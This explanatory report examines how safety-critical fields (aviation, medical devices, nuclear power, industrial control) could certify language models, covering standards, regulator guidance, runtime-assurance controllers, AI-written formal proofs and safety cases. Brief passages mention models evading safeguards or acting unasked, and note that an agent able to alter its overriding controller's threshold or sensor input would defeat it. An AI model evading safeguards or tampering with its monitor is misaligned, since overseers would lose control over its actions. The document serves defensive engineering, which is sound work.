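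The measurement in step 4 is strictest at level A. Suppose the code deploys the thrust reversers only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

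IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has four integrity levels. The National Academies suggest level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for an airliner's electronic flight controls, although aviation uses its own lettered levels. Engineers can use records of similar parts to calculate how often a relay or sensor will fail. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard lists suitable working methods for developing it at each level. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, and an engineer who does so anyway must justify it.

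These standards mainly cover faults. ISO 21448, a standard for cars, covers dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the situation is beyond the system's abilities. This describes a language model's errors better, because a model that gives a wrong dose has not broken down.

### Which steps a language model cannot meet

| Step | What happens with a language model |
|---|---|
| Write requirements that someone can check | Possible for narrow tasks, but not for open-ended ones |
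| Link requirements to code | Impossible for most behaviour |
| Test against requirements | Possible wherever requirements exist |
| Measure how much code the tests exercised | Easy, but the result means little |
| Check what a change affects | Requires repeating all the tests |
| Keep a record of every version | Possible if the supplier freezes the model |

The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and certifiers could check it in the usual way, against requirements like "multiply these two tables of numbers correctly". But the model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers that the program reads in, and engineers can't link a requirement such as "never leave out an allergy" to any particular group of them.

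Code coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, also loses its meaning for language models. In handwritten software, different situations usually take different paths through the code, so testers can find situations they forgot by looking for code that no test has run. A language model puts almost every request through the same multiplications, so a single trivial request can run nearly all the code without revealing which situations the testers forgot.

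Changing a model causes a similar problem. If a programmer corrects one formula in a conventional program, the links show which tests to repeat. But further training can slightly change every number in a model, and nobody can tell in advance which answers will change.

DO-178C lets a manufacturer propose another method that meets the same objectives. The manufacturer would then have to show that its evidence is as good, which is difficult without a way to predict the model's failures.

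### Aviation, medical devices and nuclear power

None of the main regulators accepts or rejects language models outright. The table is based on official documents from 2016 to 2025.

| Field | Possible without special approval | Closed in practice | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Office work | Flight-critical software | What evidence could replace links between requirements and code |
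| Medical devices | Paperwork; some advice to professionals | Selling a diagnostic tool for patients without authorisation | How to evaluate a product that can answer almost anything |
| Nuclear power | Searching documents | Reactor protection | How to judge AI that acts with little supervision |
| Industrial control | Any use that existing rules allow | Nothing, but official advice is against safety decisions | Which standards to apply |

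EASA's concept paper of March 2024 describes in some detail the substitute evidence for neural networks that assist people or work alongside them. The applicant must define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and freeze the network before approval. An applicant could do this for a small network that recognises runways, but it is much harder for a language model that another company trained on text from all over the internet. The concept paper is only guidance, and EASA began consulting on a first set of formal specifications in November 2025.

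The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The FAA proposes to gain experience with low-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. The roadmap is a plan of work and does not set out what an applicant must show.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software according to its purpose. Software that only handles paperwork is generally not a medical device, so hospitals could adopt AI scribes quickly. A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. This exemption doesn't cover chatbots that diagnose patients directly.

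The exemption assumes that professionals can judge the advice for themselves, which the trials with planted errors call into question.

For products that need authorisation, FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a company that trains its own model, but a company that rents one from an AI developer can't easily describe changes the developer has not announced. The FDA's advisers discussed devices based on generative AI in November 2024, including how to evaluate them before and after sale.

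The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an AI strategy in 2023 that ranks uses by autonomy, from software that offers insights to software that operates without people. In 2024, it and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators issued a paper on AI that offers principles but no criteria for approval. A reactor's safety systems must still meet existing requirements, for example that no single failure can disable them. A document search like Diablo Canyon's is not part of those systems, but a language model that decided when to shut down the reactor would have to meet requirements written for conventional equipment.

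### Advice for industrial control

The plainest official advice on language models is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks.

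The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce false information that sounds plausible. They add that companies typically use language models in business networks, sometimes on data copied from the plant, while older kinds of machine learning are more common near the equipment.

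They also recommend several precautions:

- send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in
- limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- test the system away from live equipment first
- add the new ways it can fail to existing safety procedures

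An operator could do all of these without understanding how the model works. However, the agencies also tell operators to identify the states in which an AI system gives unreliable results, and researchers struggle to predict those states for a language model.

The guidance is voluntary and comes from security agencies, not safety regulators. It offers expert judgement but no measured rates of model failure. It also doesn't settle the difficult case where an engineer asks a model whether it is safe to restart a pump, then makes the decision personally. If the engineer always accepts the model's answer, the model is in effect making the safety decision.

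CISA and its partners acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that industrial plants require. They also consider it an open question whether methods for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for these settings.

### Laws that are not yet in force

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in water, gas and electricity supplies, and AI that sorts emergency calls. They also include AI safety components of many products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems made only for military use are exempt.

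The EU has postponed these duties. The current dates are in the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

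One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The European Parliament notes that the others are still in development, so a hospital supplier has no official EU standard yet for how accurate a high-risk system must be. The missed deadlines don't prove that the science is missing, because committees can be slow for many reasons.

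*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US bill from October 2026 on military use of AI. The bill, sponsored by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days. The reports would include cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. Companies would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This would give the Pentagon better records of some failures, but none of the items Vincent lists is an error rate in ordinary use.

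### Putting limits around an untrusted model

The main engineering answer, which Worden proposes, is to add a much simpler controller that can overrule the model, and to have certifiers examine that controller instead of the model. Aviation engineers call this runtime assurance and have used it for other complex software they could not fully verify.

Suppose a water company lets an agent decide when to fill a tank that overflows at 5 metres. At full power, the pump raises the water by 2 centimetres a minute. A separate controller reads its own sensor once a minute and can close the inlet valve, which takes four minutes. The sensor may be wrong by up to 5 centimetres. The controller must therefore start closing the valve at

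5.00 − 0.02 × (1 + 4) − 0.05 = 4.85 metres

The controller doesn't restrict the agent below that level, but above it, the controller closes the valve whatever the agent commands. As long as the controller works and the figures are right, the tank can't overflow, and the calculation includes nothing about the agent. Engineers can write the controller in a few dozen lines of code, link each line to a requirement and test it thoroughly.

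Real controllers sometimes fail, so the agent's behaviour still matters. If the agent tries to overfill the tank once a year and the controller fails one time in 100, the tank will overflow about once a century. If a new version of the model makes the agent try every week, the tank will overflow about every two years. IEC 61508 applies its limits on failures on demand only to functions that act no more than once a year, so the company would have to judge the busier controller by its failures per hour. The company should record how often the agent tries to overfill the tank, even though the tank has never overflowed.

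The calculation also holds only if the agent cannot change the controller's 4.85-metre setting or supply its sensor reading.

Even a perfect controller prevents only the accidents that its designers considered. This one would let the agent leave the tank empty when firefighters needed water. It would also allow a series of commands that are harmless individually but dangerous together. If the agent could suddenly shut another valve on a pipe where water flows at one metre a second, the pressure could jump by about 12 atmospheres and burst the pipe, while the water in the tank stayed at a safe level. The designers could add rules for these dangers once someone had identified them.

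Some systems also cannot stop safely. A pump can usually switch off, but an aircraft in flight needs a simpler autopilot that can take over and land it.

The method works worst when the output is advice. Suppose a hospital's model writes 10,000 discharge summaries, of which 100 contain a dangerous error. A simple program can catch 40 of these, in which the dose is above a fixed limit or a recorded allergy is missing. No simple rule can recognise the other 60, in which the summary leaves out a test result that matters for this patient or makes a serious symptom sound minor. The check reduces dangerous errors from one in 100 summaries to about one in 167, whereas the tank's controller stopped 99 of every 100 overflows.

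The hospital could use another language model to look for the remaining 60. Suppose it flags 50 of them, along with 5 percent of the 9,900 good summaries. Only about one in 11 of its 545 warnings would be real. CISA and its partners advise operators to make this kind of comparison, because false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. The checker would also be as hard to certify as the model it was checking, and catching 50 of the 60 is optimistic, since language models often make the same errors.

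Limits are therefore most convincing as evidence when a model controls something measurable, such as a water level, speed or temperature, and has a safe state to fall back on. Much of what hospitals want from language models does not meet both conditions.

### Using AI to write software that a checker can prove

A language model can also help build a critical system without being part of it. The model writes a conventional program and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A separate program then checks the proof, as in ARIA's plans for power grids, so nobody has to trust the model. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), the checker is itself a small, verified program, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to pass.

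Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the language model Claude had produced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project.

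The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement to prove, that for any input under 64 megabytes the compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 10 to the power 150 million such inputs, far too many to test. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof checker accepted them for 239 test programs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

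OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers only the corrected version, so an operator has to install that version to benefit.

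This greatly expands what engineers can practically prove, but the guarantee is narrow. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors, and it assumes a simplified model of Linux. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, a dose calculator that always returned zero would never crash, and it could pass the same kind of check.

In the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression program, follows its published specification. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents separately built and proved another version of zlib. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are far more common in real use than RISC-V but harder to describe mathematically. The proof is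 about the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this argument in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on their work at a verification company. They accept that AI-written proofs find real bugs, but a checked proof covers only the stated specification and the assumptions behind it. If someone typed 5.85 metres instead of 4.85 in the specification for the water tank, a model could prove that the controller followed it, and the tank would still overflow. Keles (2026), an enthusiast for formal verification, raises the same concern in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, noting that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

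A supplement to the DO-178C standard already lets manufacturers replace some tests with mathematical proofs. The standard requires special approval, called qualification, for a software tool only if nobody checks its output. A manufacturer could therefore use a language model to write code without qualifying the model, as long as it verified the code by accepted means. It would need to qualify the proof checker instead, which is far easier.

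This approach suits controllers, limiters and the software that carries messages between machines. It can't replace a model that summarises patient records, because that task still has no complete specification.

### Safety cases

When no standard fits, a company can write a safety case, which divides the overall claim of safety into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators there set the goal and leave the operator to show how it will meet that goal, so a safety case can cover a new technology sooner than a detailed rulebook can.

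Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of advanced AI could use four kinds of safety argument: that a model is incapable of causing a disaster, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers assess it as safe. A hospital would mostly rely on safeguards and measured behaviour. The argument from incapability weakens as models become more capable.

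Suppose a hospital group claims that its summaries will seriously harm less than one patient a year. It produces 100,000 summaries a year and argues that one in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, that doctors catch half of these, and that one in ten of the rest harms somebody. The expected number of serious harms is

100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.5 a year

The calculation shows what the hospital has to measure. But if errors are twice as common as assumed, twice the share get past the doctors (which would mean doctors catch none), and twice the share of those cause harm, the result is eight times higher, at four a year. An author who wants to use the system can choose a slightly favourable value at each step without writing anything obviously false.

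The Royal Air Force's safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, finished in 2005, missed the danger of fuel leaking close to a very hot pipe. In 2006 that danger caused a fire that destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and left about 40 percent of the hazards open. A careful study would probably have found the danger.

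Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. This bias may be stronger with language models, since an organisation has often bought the model and reorganised its work around it before anyone writes the safety case.

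Safety cases are still useful despite this criticism, because a written argument gives outsiders specific claims to challenge, while a supplier's assurance that its model is reliable does not. The organisation can pay independent engineers to look for flaws in the argument, and it can treat the case as expired whenever the supplier changes the model. A hospital can also agree with its regulator before the audit begins on the error rate at which it will switch the tool off.
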